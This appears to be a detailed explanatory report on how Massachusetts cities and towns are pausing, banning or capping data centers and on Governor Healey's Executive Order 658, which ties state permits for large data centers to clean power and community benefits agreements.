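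The resolution creating the committee gave it ten members: three councilors, two city department heads, and five residents with expertise in data processing or in the environmental, economic or community effects of data centers. The committee is due to report by 1 April 2027. WHMP's *Northampton is taking a closer look at the potential impact* (2026) reported in September that the council had approved the committee, while Cammalleri (2026) dated the vote to October, so the council may have voted twice. In November councilors were still debating whether to add someone from the Board of Health.

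They also disagreed about which data centers to pause. Councilor Christopher Stratton wanted the moratorium to apply only to data centers above a certain size, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported, and planned an amendment based on electricity supply. He asked whether the city might want some modest-sized businesses that store data for other companies. He also wanted to let other kinds of businesses run computers for their own use.

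Councilor Meg Robbins proposed to exempt computer rooms and telecommunications equipment that are only a minor part of some other lawful use. She had in mind the $5 million recently awarded to Holyoke for a quantum computing complex. Her amendment would protect an insurance office with a server room, or a phone company's equipment in the basement of a shop. It would not help a small company whose whole business is renting out servers, which only a size limit like Stratton's could help.

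A size limit would require the council to choose a number before its committee had studied the matter. Even a data center at Mansfield's 2 MW limit, the obvious one to copy, could use as much electricity as about a fifth of Northampton's homes. A one-year pause on all data centers avoids that choice but makes a few small companies wait.

The debate over electricity limits continued until the final vote on 5 November, when the council unanimously adopted the moratorium (Cammalleri, 2026). The moratorium took effect immediately, according to WHMP's *Northampton is putting the brakes on AI data centers* (2026). Cammalleri described the proposal as a pause on commercial data centers, so it presumably would not apply to computers that Smith College in Northampton runs for its own teaching and research.

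### Easthampton and Agawam

Easthampton's Planning Board unanimously supported a draft moratorium on 15 September (Ferland, 2026, *Easthamtpon moves to pause data centers*). The council must have adopted it by 2 November, when Cammalleri listed Easthampton among the cities with moratoriums.

Ferland described the draft as a temporary ban on AI data centers. If the final ordinance is limited to AI, the building inspector may have to decide what a developer's customers will use their servers for, which can change from month to month. Greenfield's inspector only has to look at the building and its equipment.

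Agawam, across the Connecticut River from Springfield, adopted a 270-day moratorium. The Reminder mentioned it on 10 September as already approved, so it will expire by 7 June 2027. It may be the first in the region to expire, which would make Agawam an early test of whether these pauses lead to permanent rules.

### Athol and the smaller towns

Athol took more than three months to go from a draft in August to the vote on 30 November. The attorney general still has to review the moratorium, so three months may pass before the town knows for certain that it is valid. A rejection is unlikely because the office has already approved Shutesbury's moratorium.

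Towns also have fewer chances than cities to adopt permanent rules, because town meetings happen much less often than council meetings. Athol will probably have to finish its bylaw in time for a regular meeting in the spring of 2027 or call a special one in the fall. If the bylaw doesn't get a two-thirds vote at that meeting, the moratorium could expire before the town can try again.

Gill's one-year pause and the one proposed in Heath also cover batteries, the part most likely to fail the attorney general's review.

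The evidence that Southwick has paused data centers is one remark by a resident, Rachelle Randall. She urged Westfield's council on 6 July to pass its moratorium and said, "We did in our town," according to The Reminder's *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium* (2026). She worried that a data center in Westfield would raise utility costs for its neighbors. A Southwick moratorium couldn't prevent that, since it would apply only to construction in Southwick.

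Amherst has moved more slowly than its neighbors and is still choosing between a ban and a moratorium. The delay carries a small risk that a developer will freeze the old zoning by filing a subdivision plan before the town acts. East Longmeadow and Deerfield were discussing data centers in the fall but had not adopted any restrictions.

### What a year of study can produce

A year is long enough to write and adopt a zoning rule, even for a small city. Northampton adopted its moratorium nine weeks after it was introduced. If the council and planning board held a joint hearing and used all the time the Zoning Act allows, the process would take 169 days: 14 to send the proposal to the planning board, 65 to hold the hearing and 90 to vote.

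A council should therefore have a draft about five and a half months before its moratorium expires to be sure of finishing in time. That means 18 January 2027 for Westfield, 31 March for Greenfield and 20 May for Northampton. Westfield has the earliest date and has also set itself the hardest questions. Northampton's committee is due to report on 1 April, which leaves seven weeks to turn its findings into a draft ordinance, or longer if the council moves as quickly as it did in the fall.

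The cities have few people to do this work. WHMP reported in November that Easthampton's budget problems were hurting its Planning Department and that the city did not plan to fill an associate-level position there. Greenfield is relying on its planning department, which also handles the city's other planning. Northampton's committee has five residents with relevant expertise, an inexpensive way for a small city to get help, though volunteers have limited time.

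Westfield is counting on outside scientists. Mello said researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had agreed to answer questions, and she hoped to work with people from Harvard too. They could tell the city a lot about its aquifer and how air moves through the valley, but they can't measure the health effects of a data center that doesn't exist, which would depend on its size, its cooling system and how often it ran its generators. The committee may get better results by deciding which areas are too sensitive for any data center and leaving the rest to a review of each project.

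These communities can now work from at least two Massachusetts models. Meg Magrath-Smith, the Holyoke councilor, told WAMC in July that no community had a finished ordinance to look at until Mansfield adopted one in late April. Southborough's special permit rules have since passed the attorney general's review. A planner could adapt one of these models in a few weeks, and several small towns could share the same draft.

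The studies would be useful even if they only corrected the figures councilors had been using. Bolduc told her colleagues in June that one megawatt-hour could supply 300 homes for a day. At 600 kilowatt-hours per home a month, it would supply about 50. She also said that data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, a figure that also appeared in coverage of Northampton's debate. A data center cooled entirely by evaporation would need to draw about 520 MW to use that much. The maximum for a 20 MW site is closer to 190,000 gallons a day. A committee that plans for the larger number may write rules that don't suit the projects its city is likely to see.

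Small cities can also make developers pay for much of the research. Massachusetts law lets planning boards charge applicants for outside experts to review their proposals. An ordinance could require each applicant to measure the existing noise at the nearest homes, predict how much the project would add, and pay an independent engineer to check the prediction. The city would then only have to decide how much noise to allow.

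Enforcement is harder to delegate. Greenfield's ordinance calls for the planning department to emphasize enforcement in any rules it proposes, including limits on how a data center operates after it opens. In Lowell, neighbors used a drone to show that Markley had more generators on its site than, they say, it had reported to the state. A city with an understaffed planning department is unlikely to do better than those neighbors by relying on inspections. It could instead require the operator to publish noise-meter readings and generator logs so that neighbors can check them.

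If a community doesn't finish its new rules before its moratorium ends, the consequences depend on its old zoning. In Westfield, a developer could again apply for a special permit like the one the Planning Board unanimously granted Servistar in 2021. The board could still refuse or attach conditions, but without the new standards the city was meant to write during the moratorium.

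## How do outright bans and size limits work, and who has adopted them?

By December 2026, Holyoke and Shutesbury had banned data centers, and Mansfield had voted to allow only those of 2 MW or less. Wilmington, north of Boston, had considered the same limit. New Bedford, on the south coast, had considered banning data centers until it wrote rules.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban or a size limit stays in force until two-thirds of a council or town meeting votes to change it.

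### The Holyoke proposal

Chestnut River Power and Infrastructure, a Boston developer, wanted to put a 20 MW data center in the former Hampden Papers mill at 100 Water Street. The mill is in the Flats, a neighborhood by the Connecticut River, and its most recent occupants grew marijuana. Gelinas reported that the company had not bought the property or applied for permits.

Ben Marshall, the company's co-managing director, said the $200 million project would create construction work for local trades and generate $2 million a year in property tax for the city. The tax would come to about $53 per resident, compared with roughly $5 in Lowell after Markley's tax break.

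The data center would buy its electricity from Holyoke Gas & Electric, the city's light plant, under a contract meant to make it pay the full cost. Marshall and Mayor Joshua Garcia both said other customers' bills would not rise, but that would depend on the contract. Marshall described the supply as Holyoke's own hydropower. If the data center took hydropower that now goes to homes, the utility would have to buy replacement power, possibly at a higher price.

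The preliminary estimate for cooling water was 250,000 gallons a day, about what a tenth of Holyoke's residents use at home. A 20 MW site would evaporate at most about 190,000 gallons a day, but cooling towers also have to drain some water as minerals build up. Marshall said the city's water system could supply far more than the project needed. Councilor Michael Sullivan told a committee that the project would not affect the water supply "at all," and protesters booed him.

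At least 100 people protested outside City Hall on 11 June. Arianna Ketchakev, a robotics engineer who grew up in Holyoke, said developers had the resources to shape what the public heard and were taking advantage of a city where many people's first language isn't English. She warned that the project would harm every town downstream. The amount of water would hardly matter, because the river carries billions of gallons a day past the city, but chemicals in the wastewater could matter. Other protesters feared that the data center would harvest their personal information. Zoning can do little to prevent that, because a company can store the same information in another state.

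Garcia put the project at 21 MW and argued that it was nothing like the gigawatt campuses people had read about. He called it comparable to the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which had run in Holyoke since 2012 without harming the water or power supply. Gigawatt campuses are indeed about 50 times larger, but the computing center was a less accurate comparison, because the ban the council later passed limits it to 12 MW.

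### Holyoke's ban

The council had nearly finished work on a ban before most residents heard about the project. The council received a proposed ban on 20 January, and public hearings ended on 14 April, according to The Reminder's *Proposed Holyoke data center causes heated debate* (2026). Reports of the developer's interest surfaced around the start of June, according to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026). Marshall therefore had no chance to present his project at the formal hearings, although he could have followed the proposed ban since January.

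On 2 June the council debated the ban at length and sent it back to the Ordinance Committee. The council had 90 days from the April hearing to vote, which gave it until 13 July.

The committee also considered a two-year moratorium and rejected it 3–2. The full council was still considering both the ban and the moratorium on 16 June, according to WAMC's *Holyoke councilors mull data center ban as developer seeks former complex* (2026). Councilors Israel Rivera and Anne Thalheimer wanted more than a pause. Council President Tessa Murphy-Romboletti objected to permanently banning any industry without a timeframe and a commitment to write proper regulations. Councilor Linda Vacon wanted more information first.

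The ban passed 9–4, with no votes to spare, and any five councilors can now block its repeal.

The amendment has four parts, according to The Reminder's *Holyoke bans future data center developments* (2026):

- It defines a data center as one or more buildings that house high-performance servers, along with the storage, networking and other equipment needed to handle data.
- It removes data storage from the zoning code's definition of a warehouse.
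- It adds data centers to the table of uses, with a "no" in every zone.
- It lets the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center continue as a permitted use, up to 12 MW.

Holyoke's council removed "the storage of data and digital information" from the city's definition of a warehouse. Under the old definition, a developer could have argued that the city allowed data centers wherever it allowed warehouses.

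Local news outlets disagreed about what the ban covers. Gelinas, WHMP's *Holyoke Approves A City Wide Ban on Data Centers* (2026) and the Daily Hampshire Gazette's July article *State lawmakers push for strict data center rules* reported that it applies to AI data centers above 12 MW. NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026) described a ban on all future data centers, with an exemption for the existing one. The Reminder, which went through the amendment part by part, mentioned 12 MW only as the limit on the computing center.

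NEPM and The Reminder are probably right, and the other outlets seem to have mistaken the exemption's limit for the ban's threshold. The definition that The Reminder quoted also doesn't mention AI. Holyoke's ordinance therefore appears to prohibit new data centers of any size, whether or not they run AI, although it is commonly described as an AI ban. If so, a developer can't challenge it for arbitrarily singling out AI.

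### What became of the project

The Reminder reported that the Water Street project would not continue, but Marshall told Gelinas that the company was "not closing the door" and wanted to find an approach that worked for the city. He told NEPM that people had been afraid of giant campuses elsewhere and that his company "didn't get enough chance" to explain the difference.

Chestnut River had no permit that would exempt it from the new rule. The mayor could have vetoed the ban, but WAMC reported in July that it was in effect, and Cammalleri still listed it in November. Unless the council changes the zoning, the company can't build a data center of any size in Holyoke.

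On the night of the vote, Murphy-Romboletti, who opposed the ban, and Meg Magrath-Smith, who supported it, proposed an eight-member committee to study data centers and recommend zoning and permit rules. It would have lasted until 30 June 2027. Holyoke Gas & Electric, the water department and the computing center would each have had a seat, and residents would have had one. The utility would have known the most about the city's power supply, but it also stood to gain a very large customer.

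The council sent the plan to the Ordinance Committee. By July, Magrath-Smith was describing a version of the proposed committee with many community members and expected the council to consider it in August. It is unclear whether the council ever created the proposed committee.

Magrath-Smith has suggested that the council could eventually replace the ban with a rule like Mansfield's, which has a 2 MW cap. That would not revive the Water Street project, which was ten times too large, and the computing center would still need its exemption because its limit is 12 MW.

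### Shutesbury's ban

Shutesbury did not vote on a data center moratorium on 9 May 2026, although BINJ had reported that spring that it would. The Town of Shutesbury's *2026 Annual Town Meeting Minutes* (2026) list 33 articles for that day, none of which concerns data centers.

Shutesbury voters passed a combined moratorium and prohibition on 30 September 2025. Under the text in the Town of Shutesbury's *Special Town Meeting Minutes* (2025), the moratorium ended on 20 June 2026. The prohibition has no end date, so the town still has a ban.

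The ban was a precaution. Minutes from the Shutesbury Planning Board (2025) record its chair, Nathan Murphy, saying in December 2025 that nobody had proposed a data center in the town. But a solar project on a wooded tract had surprised officials a few years earlier. Board member Michael DeChiara told the Amherst Bulletin (2025) that AI was growing rapidly and that "we wanted to have a little breathing room."

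The discussion at the Shutesbury Planning Board's hearing was more favorable to data centers than the result suggests. Gayle Huntress, who chairs the town's municipal light plant, said that its broadband network could serve any data center except a massive one and that the revenue could lower residents' fees. The board's notes record interest in allowing data centers by special permit, and concern that the town might prohibit them in the long term. The notes also record worries about water, since some private wells had failed in dry spells.

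The moratorium was supposed to give the board time to write rules for the spring 2026 town meeting, which is probably what BINJ had in mind. The board did write them. The draft in Shutesbury Planning Board's *Data Centers* (2026) would have replaced the ban with these limits:

- A "micro" data center of up to 150 square feet could go in any district after a review of its site plan.
- A "small" one of up to 5,000 square feet would need a special permit and could go in only two of the town's four districts.
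- Anything larger would remain illegal.
- No data center could use diesel generators or cool itself with water drawn from the site.
- The owner would have to guarantee the cost of removing the building.

An area limit controls electricity use only loosely. At the power density Servistar planned in Westfield, a 5,000-square-foot building would draw between 0.6 and 0.8 MW, but AI servers can draw several times as much in the same space. The draft limits battery storage to 250 kilowatt-hours, which would run a 0.6 MW building for 25 minutes. An operator who wanted longer backup would need a propane or natural gas generator.

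On 9 February the board scheduled a public hearing on the draft for 9 March (Shutesbury Planning Board, 2026). Shutesbury had given itself nearly nine months to write rules, but the detailed draft did not reach the May town meeting, and it is unclear why. The ban remained in force because voters had no chance to replace it.

### Mansfield, Wilmington and New Bedford

Mansfield's town meeting adopted a size limit on data centers on 5 May 2026. Hoodline's *Mansfield Pulls Plug On Mega Data Centers* (2026) reported that the bylaw sorts data centers into three tiers by expected peak electricity demand. It allows only the lowest tier, up to 2 MW, and only with a special permit and in certain districts.

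In mid-June the bylaw was still waiting for the attorney general's approval. The office should have decided by about early September, or early December if it extended its review, but the outcome is unclear. Holyoke, as a city, could adopt a similar limit without waiting for that decision.

A limit in megawatts is closely tied to what neighbors worry about, because a data center's electricity use largely determines how much heat it has to remove and how much cooling equipment and backup power it needs. The limit also stays meaningful as servers become more compact. But a town has to decide how to count related buildings, or a developer could propose five 2 MW data centers on neighboring lots. It also needs a way to check the operator's actual demand after the building opens. Mansfield, for example, sorts projects by estimated demand.

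In June, Wilmington's Economic Development Committee endorsed a moratorium on data centers and recommended a special town meeting, according to Wilmington Apple's *Wilmington Economic Development Committee endorses mortarium on data centers* (2026). By September the town was considering a permanent bylaw instead. Chen (2026), in *Wilmington MA Proposes Ban on Large Data Centers*, reported that the bylaw would cap data centers at 2 MW and that a public hearing was set for 29 September. It is unclear whether voters have adopted it.

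New Bedford considered a data center ban that had no end date but that the city intended to be temporary. Ferguson (2026) reported on 27 October, in *New Bedford advances measure to ban data centers*, that the ban was meant to give planners more time to research a possible approval process. The measure had advanced by then, but it is unclear whether it received final approval.

This approach lets planners work without a deadline and avoids the risk that a developer applies the day after a moratorium expires. But if New Bedford's planners never finish, the ban stays, as it did in Shutesbury. A developer might then argue that the ban is in effect an endless moratorium, which would be harder to defend than an ordinary ban on a use.

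### A 10 MW project under each rule

A 10 MW data center in an empty factory would be half the size of the Holyoke proposal, use as much electricity as about 12,000 homes, and fall below the state's 25 MW threshold.

| Rule | What happens to the project | What the developer could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Holyoke's ban | The city refuses it in every zone | Persuade nine councilors to change the zoning |
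| Shutesbury's ban | The town refuses it in every district | Persuade two-thirds of a town meeting |
| A 2 MW cap, as in Mansfield | The town refuses it at 10 MW | Shrink it by 80% and apply for a special permit |
| New Bedford's proposed ban | The city refuses it for now | Wait for new rules, with no deadline |
| A special permit rule, as in Southborough | A local board approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions | Accept the conditions or appeal |

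The confusion over Holyoke's 12 MW figure affects whether the ban would apply to this project. Several outlets reported that the ban covered only data centers above 12 MW, which would exempt a 10 MW project, but the text The Reminder described would cover it.

Under a 2 MW cap, the developer would probably leave. The data center would be 80% smaller, but the costs of connecting to the grid, securing the building and staffing it around the clock would not fall by as much. The cap would mainly suit other kinds of businesses, such as those that store data for local firms or need servers close to their users.

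The special permit rule is the only one in the table that allows the 10 MW project at its full size. The board could require a cooling system that reuses its water, quieter fans, or limits on when the operator tests its generators. Unlike a ban, a special permit would require the community to evaluate the project properly and enforce the conditions for decades. Residents would also have to trust the board, and Westfield's board voted unanimously in 2021 for a campus that many residents now oppose.

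Strict standards can turn a special permit rule into something close to a ban. Under Southborough's 1,000-foot setback, for example, a square lot with houses on all four sides would have to be larger than 92 acres to fit any building, so an old factory in a residential neighborhood would not qualify.

### What counts as a data center

Hospitals, universities and offices have server rooms, so a rule that defines "data center" too broadly could prohibit those rooms. Limiting the rule to "AI data centers" would not solve the problem, because a hospital might use AI to read X-rays, and a building inspector can't tell what software a server runs by looking at it.

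Shutesbury's planners noticed early that some definitions of a data center would include the elementary school and Shutesbury.net, the town's broadband network. The definition that voters adopted covers a facility that handles "large amounts of data" if that is its principal use or if it operates in a "standalone capacity." This clearly excludes a school, because its main use is teaching.

It is less clear whether the broadband network counts as a data center. Its equipment sits in a separate hut, for which the town budgeted $3,600 of electricity in the 2027 fiscal year. At 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hut uses about as much as two homes. The hut's principal use is handling data, so the answer depends on what "large amounts" means. The existing hut can stay, but the town might have to decide before building a second one. The planning board's draft would have solved this by allowing data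 centers of up to 150 square feet in every district.

Holyoke's definition of a data center sets no minimum size and doesn't require housing servers to be the building's main use. Taken literally, it could cover a hospital or an office building that houses "high-performance" servers. The Reminder's account of the amendment doesn't define that term. An inspector would probably treat a hospital's server room as part of the hospital, because zoning normally allows equipment that only serves a building's main use, but stating this in the ordinance would be safer.

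Holyoke exempts the universities' existing computing center by name, but the exemption doesn't cover a second one. For a second center, a university might have to go to court to claim the state's protection for educational uses. The quantum computing complex planned for Holyoke could raise the same issue if it doesn't count as part of the exempt center.

Rob Fasulo, a Wilmington resident who wanted a permanent ban, told the Economic Development Committee that the definition of a data center should not alienate companies like Analog Devices, a chipmaker and large local employer. He also wanted language flexible enough to keep up with the technology. These aims conflict somewhat, because a more flexible definition makes it harder for a company to know whether its own computers are legal.

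A draft from Rochester, New Hampshire, deals with server rooms more directly. It excludes those that are "accessory" to the property's main use, meaning that they serve that use, such as an office, school, hospital, factory or shop, according to the City of Rochester's *City Council holds public hearing to discuss data centers in Rochester*. Meg Robbins proposed a similar exemption in Northampton. Greenfield instead uses a percentage of floor area, which is easier to measure but can cover a small online shop.

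An exemption for accessory server rooms leaves a gap, because a server room that serves a hospital or factory can still be very large. A 5 MW server hall behind a hospital would need about as much cooling and backup power as a commercial data center of that size, and would make about as much noise for neighbors. A community could close this gap by exempting accessory server rooms only up to a set number of megawatts and requiring a special permit above that.

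## What must a large data center now do to get state permits?

Before Massachusetts agencies will issue permits for a data center that draws more than 25 MW, the developer must show that the project conforms to the Framework, Governor Healey's June statement of what the state expects from data centers. The developer must also submit a community benefits agreement, a contract that promises benefits and protections to the community around the site. Executive Order 658 has required both since Healey signed it on 8 September 2026.

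Under the same order, a large data center must obtain enough new clean electricity to cover all its use, or pay into a fund for other customers. The state had until 31 December to set up the payment, so in early December developers still didn't know how much it would be.

### The Framework

The Healey-Driscoll Administration, named for the governor and Lieutenant Governor Kim Driscoll, published the Framework on 25 June. Its basic principle is that residents and businesses should not bear the costs or burdens of a data center. It covers eight areas:

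| Area | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Bring or pay for clean power equal to all of the data center's demand |
| Efficiency and flexibility | Use less power when the grid is strained, and install solar panels and batteries |
| Air and noise | Replace diesel backup generators with cleaner equipment where feasible, and limit noise |
| Water | Show that there is enough water, pay for any new pipes or treatment, and plan for droughts |
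| Jobs | Hire locally, train workers and negotiate labor agreements |
| Community | Consult residents early and offer benefits beyond what the law already requires |
| Local economy | Work with Massachusetts suppliers and avoid land set aside for other priorities |
| Openness | Publish the site's size, energy use, water use and expected expansion |

The Framework was voluntary until the order made much of it binding, according to Bloomberg's *Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy* (Ryan and Chediak, 2026). At first, it mattered most to companies that wanted the sales tax exemption. Healey paused the exemption program on the day of the order, before anyone had applied, according to GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026).

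The text works better as advice than as a permit condition because most of the specific measures are examples, and several apply only where feasible. A developer can't tell from it how many local workers to hire or how many batteries to install. The electricity requirements are firmer, since the project must pay the full cost of the power supply and grid upgrades it needs, and its energy must come from clean sources.

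### Which projects the order covers

The order applies to data centers built or expanded after 8 September, according to *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a section-by-section account by Pierce Atwood, a law firm that advises on land use. The order covers new data centers with peak demand above 25 MW and appears to cover expansions that add more than 25 MW.

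| Project | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|
| A new 20 MW data center, like the Holyoke proposal | No |
| A new 30 MW data center | Yes |
| Servistar's Westfield campus, at about 300 MW | Probably |
| The Sutton campus, at 900 MW | Yes |
| An existing 30 MW data center that adds 10 MW | Probably not |
| A new 20 MW data center that adds another 20 MW five years later | Probably not |

The last case could be a loophole, because a developer could end up with a 40 MW site without meeting the new conditions, though agencies might treat the two stages as one project. The Framework also calls on developers to disclose any expansion they reasonably expect, but the developer of a 20 MW project doesn't have to prove that the project conforms.

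A project the size of Holyoke's would face only local rules and ordinary state permits, such as approval for its diesel generators. The state would not require it to sign a community benefits agreement or provide any new clean power.

Healey said at her press conference that the order would apply only to future projects. Pierce Atwood's lawyers say it is unclear what this means in practice, since a project may have only some of its permits. Servistar, for example, is suing to keep a local permit from 2021 but never filed for its state environmental permits. Its campus would probably have to meet the new conditions even if Servistar won in court.

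*Massachusetts Establishes New Framework for Data Center Development*, a summary by another law firm, Mintz, reports narrow exemptions for certain facilities associated with accredited colleges and universities, medical institutions, academic research and state-sponsored programs. Pierce Atwood's account doesn't mention exemptions, and Mintz doesn't explain how close the association has to be. A company might build a 40 MW data center, rent a few rooms to a hospital and claim an exemption. The universities' computing center in Holyoke is unlikely to need an exemption because the city's zoning limits it to 12 MW.

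### Which permits the state holds back

The Massachusetts Municipal Association, which represents the state's cities and towns, names three of the agencies that must apply the order:

- MassDEP, the state's environmental protection department, issues air permits for generators and regulates large water withdrawals.
- The Energy Facilities Siting Board reviews large power plants and transmission lines.
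- The Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act Office reviews the environmental effects of big projects before other state agencies issue their permits.

The Siting Board has its own 25 MW threshold, which applies to the electricity a site can generate, while the order's threshold applies to the electricity a data center uses. A 100 MW data center that took all its power from the grid would be far above the order's threshold but would have no power plant for the Siting Board to review.

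Suppose a developer wants to build a 30 MW data center in an industrial district. The process would probably go roughly like this:

1. The developer applies for whatever zoning approval the city or town requires. In Northampton or Greenfield, the project would stop here until the moratorium ended.
2. The developer meets residents and local groups to find out what they want from the project.
3. The developer consults the state's Office of Environmental Justice and Equity, which confirms that there was "meaningful engagement" with the community.
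4. The developer submits a signed community benefits agreement, and the same office decides whether it meets the state's standards.
5. The developer shows the permitting agencies that the project conforms to the Framework.
6. Each agency applies its usual rules and then issues or refuses its permit.

The Framework doesn't contain a checklist that a developer could fill out for step 5. The order directs the agencies to amend their regulations to match the Framework, "consistent with existing authorities." MassDEP must also write protocols for protecting water and evaluate greenhouse gas emissions, the latter together with the Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs, which oversees MassDEP. Until these rules are finished, a developer would presumably have to negotiate with each agency over what conforms to the Framework.

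The Framework includes labor agreements among its examples of responsible practice, but a separate section of the order only tells agencies to encourage them. MassDEP would have a weak case for refusing an air permit because a developer wouldn't sign a labor agreement.

### Who signs the community benefits agreement

The Massachusetts Municipal Association says the agreement is with the host community, which suggests that the mayor or selectboard has to sign. But Pierce Atwood writes that under the order, the developer needs an agreement with "key stakeholders," which could mean the city government, a neighborhood association, a labor union or an environmental group.

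If a city council refused to sign but a neighborhood group accepted the developer's offer, the order would leave it to the Office of Environmental Justice and Equity alone to decide whether the group's signature was enough. The office is part of the Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs, whose secretary works for the governor, so the state has the final say on whether the community has agreed.

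The agreement should provide benefits beyond what the developer already has to do. Making fans quieter than the state's noise limit requires might count, but muffling them just enough to meet the limit wouldn't. The Framework also mentions local investments, infrastructure improvements and community services. For example, a developer could pay for a new water main that serves the surrounding streets, or for air monitors near the closest homes.

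It is unclear whether Markley's promise to hire locally in Lowell covered people from nearby towns. A better agreement would name the eligible towns, set a deadline and specify what the company owes if it falls short.

Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If only the city signs with the company and later loses interest, the neighbors may have no way to hold the company to its promises. They would be better protected if an organization representing them also signed.

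### The clean power requirement

Massachusetts's existing Clean Energy Standard requires electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from clean sources. Suppliers that fall short make an "alternative compliance payment" for each missing megawatt-hour. Executive Order 658 applies a similar system to large data centers, but they must cover all of their electricity use.

The power has to come from "incremental" new generation that qualifies under the standard, such as wind or solar. The generation doesn't have to be on the site. Under the Framework, a developer could pay for a wind farm in Maine as long as it could deliver its electricity to New England's grid.

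A 30 MW data center running at full load all year would use 262,800 megawatt-hours. Solar panels in New England produce on average roughly a sixth of their maximum output, so the developer would need about 180 MW of panels to generate that much. At five acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 900 acres, nearly six times the area of the Westfield campus site. A developer in western Massachusetts would probably have to look elsewhere for much of this power.

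Ryan and Chediak reported that the requirement appeared to be unique among the states, although others were considering one. Pennsylvania's governor had issued a weaker order in August, requiring that a growing share of data centers' power come from clean sources. Massachusetts had counted on offshore wind for much of its new clean power, but President Trump's opposition has made offshore wind harder to build.

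### What a data center would pay if it fell short

MassDEP had apparently not published a payment rate for data centers by early December. The existing rate for suppliers is $35 per megawatt-hour, according to MassDEP's *310 CMR 7.75* (2026), a guide to the Clean Energy Standard updated in November. The table below uses that rate as an illustration for the 30 MW site, but the rate for data centers could be higher or lower.

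| New clean power the developer obtains | Shortfall in a year | Payment at $35 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262,800 megawatt-hours | $9.2 million |
| Half of what the site uses | 131,400 megawatt-hours | $4.6 million |
| 90% of what the site uses | 26,280 megawatt-hours | $0.9 million |
| All of what the site uses | Nothing | Nothing |

A payment of $35 per megawatt-hour, or 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, would add about 15% to the cost of power for a data center paying the state's commercial average of 24 cents, and 35% for one paying 10 cents. It would also give developers a reason to stay just under the threshold, because a 26 MW site that obtained no clean power would owe about $8 million a year, while a 25 MW site would owe nothing.

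The payments go to a new Ratepayer Protection Fund, which the state must use to lower the cost of electricity supply for all customers. Massachusetts used about 45 million megawatt-hours in 2019. If the state spread a $9.2 million payment evenly over that amount, a home that used 7.2 megawatt-hours a year would save about $1.50. The 900 MW campus in Sutton would owe $276 million a year if it obtained no clean power, and the same home would save about $44. Customers would still be worse off if the campus raised prices by more than about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

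It isn't clear whether the payment is meant to be temporary. Healey said in September that data centers without their own clean energy would have to pay "until their own supply is in place," GBH reported. But the descriptions of the order include no time limit, so a company might be able to pay every year instead. Paying would be cheaper if new clean power cost over $35 per megawatt-hour more than ordinary power. Suppliers already make such payments under the existing standard, and in 2024 they covered about 1.8 million megawatt-hours this way, roughly a seventh of what they owed.

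The Legislature could also object to how a governor uses the money, although there is a recent precedent. In October, Healey ordered heating relief for low- and middle-income households and funded it with the fees that suppliers pay under the state's clean energy rules (DiGangi, 2026, *Massachusetts shifts clean energy funds to help heat homes this winter*). The state can evidently turn such payments into help with household bills fairly quickly, and it can also change who gets that help.

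### What MassDEP still has to define

The order's effect depends largely on how MassDEP defines "incremental." A new transmission line began bringing large amounts of hydropower from Quebec into New England in 2026. By the end of October, it had delivered about 6.6 million megawatt-hours of qualifying clean power. Massachusetts suppliers needed only about 2.6 million for the whole year to meet the part of the standard that this power counts toward. If data centers could claim some of the surplus, they might satisfy the order without anyone building a new wind turbine or solar panel. The word "incremental" suggests that they can't, but MassDEP would have to make that explicit in the rules.

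The order also measures clean power over a whole year. A data center could comply by buying enough solar power to match its annual use, even if most of that power was produced in summer and the data center still drew on gas plants on January nights, when gas is scarce. This could raise prices for other customers. Spain is considering a stricter rule that would require data centers to match their consumption with renewable power hour by hour, according to TaiyangNews' *Massachusetts Sets Clean Energy Rules For Data Centers* (2026), a solar trade press report.

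The order puts the requirement on the data center rather than its electricity supplier. This matters in western Massachusetts because the existing Clean Energy Standard doesn't apply to municipal light plants like those in Holyoke and Westfield. A large data center served by one of these plants would presumably still have to obtain clean power or pay.

TaiyangNews reported that the Department of Public Utilities would develop special rates for very large customers, so that others don't pay for the local grid upgrades a data center needs. These rates may not protect people in Holyoke or Westfield, because municipal light plants there set their own rates. Those cities would have to write similar terms into their contracts with a developer.

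### Secrecy and public reporting

The order bans non-disclosure agreements between state agencies and data centers. Developers often ask officials to sign these agreements, which can keep a company's name or its plans for power and water secret until late in the process.

The order apparently forbids only state agencies to sign secrecy agreements, though the Framework says that municipalities should avoid them too. A mayor or private landowner could still promise a developer secrecy, so the 14 months of quiet negotiations over the Westfield site could happen again. Cities could pass ordinances against secret talks with their own officials.

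Under the Framework, data centers should also publish information when they get their permits, including peak energy demand, water use, on-site fuel use and an inventory of hazardous substances. They should update this information regularly and have it independently verified. Developers should disclose whether they have asked to connect to the grid in more than one place. A company comparing three sites may file three requests but build only once, which makes future demand look larger than it will be.

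Independent verification would have been useful in the dispute over how many generators Markley had in Lowell. But the order only tells the Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs to write guidance on annual reporting. It sets no penalty for a data center that files a false report or fails to file one.

### The documents due by 31 December

The state gave itself until the end of 2026 to finish both the payment mechanism and a guide for cities and towns on evaluating data center proposals. No draft of either seems to have appeared by early December. Klein reported on 4 December that the state was still considering restrictions.

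The Framework promised a municipal guide in June, and the order added the deadline. State officials have to consult many groups as they write it, including municipalities, regional planning agencies, utilities, unions, environmental justice groups, businesses and the attorney general's office. That could make the guide more useful, but it is a lot to fit into less than four months.

Several western communities could use the guide soon. Even if the state meets its deadline, Amherst will have less than a week with the guide before its hearing resumes, and Westfield will have less than three weeks before it should have drafted its permanent rules.

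The order also directs state agencies to answer information requests from municipalities that are "actively evaluating" a proposed data center. Sutton clearly qualifies, but most communities in western Massachusetts have no proposal to evaluate, so they may have to rely on the guide.

### Is a community's "no" final?

"Unless a community says yes to a data center, we're saying no," Healey said when she signed the order, according to The New Bedford Light's *Data centers subjected to local approvals under Healey order*. Her promise goes further than the order's text, although in many places a community's refusal would stop a project anyway.

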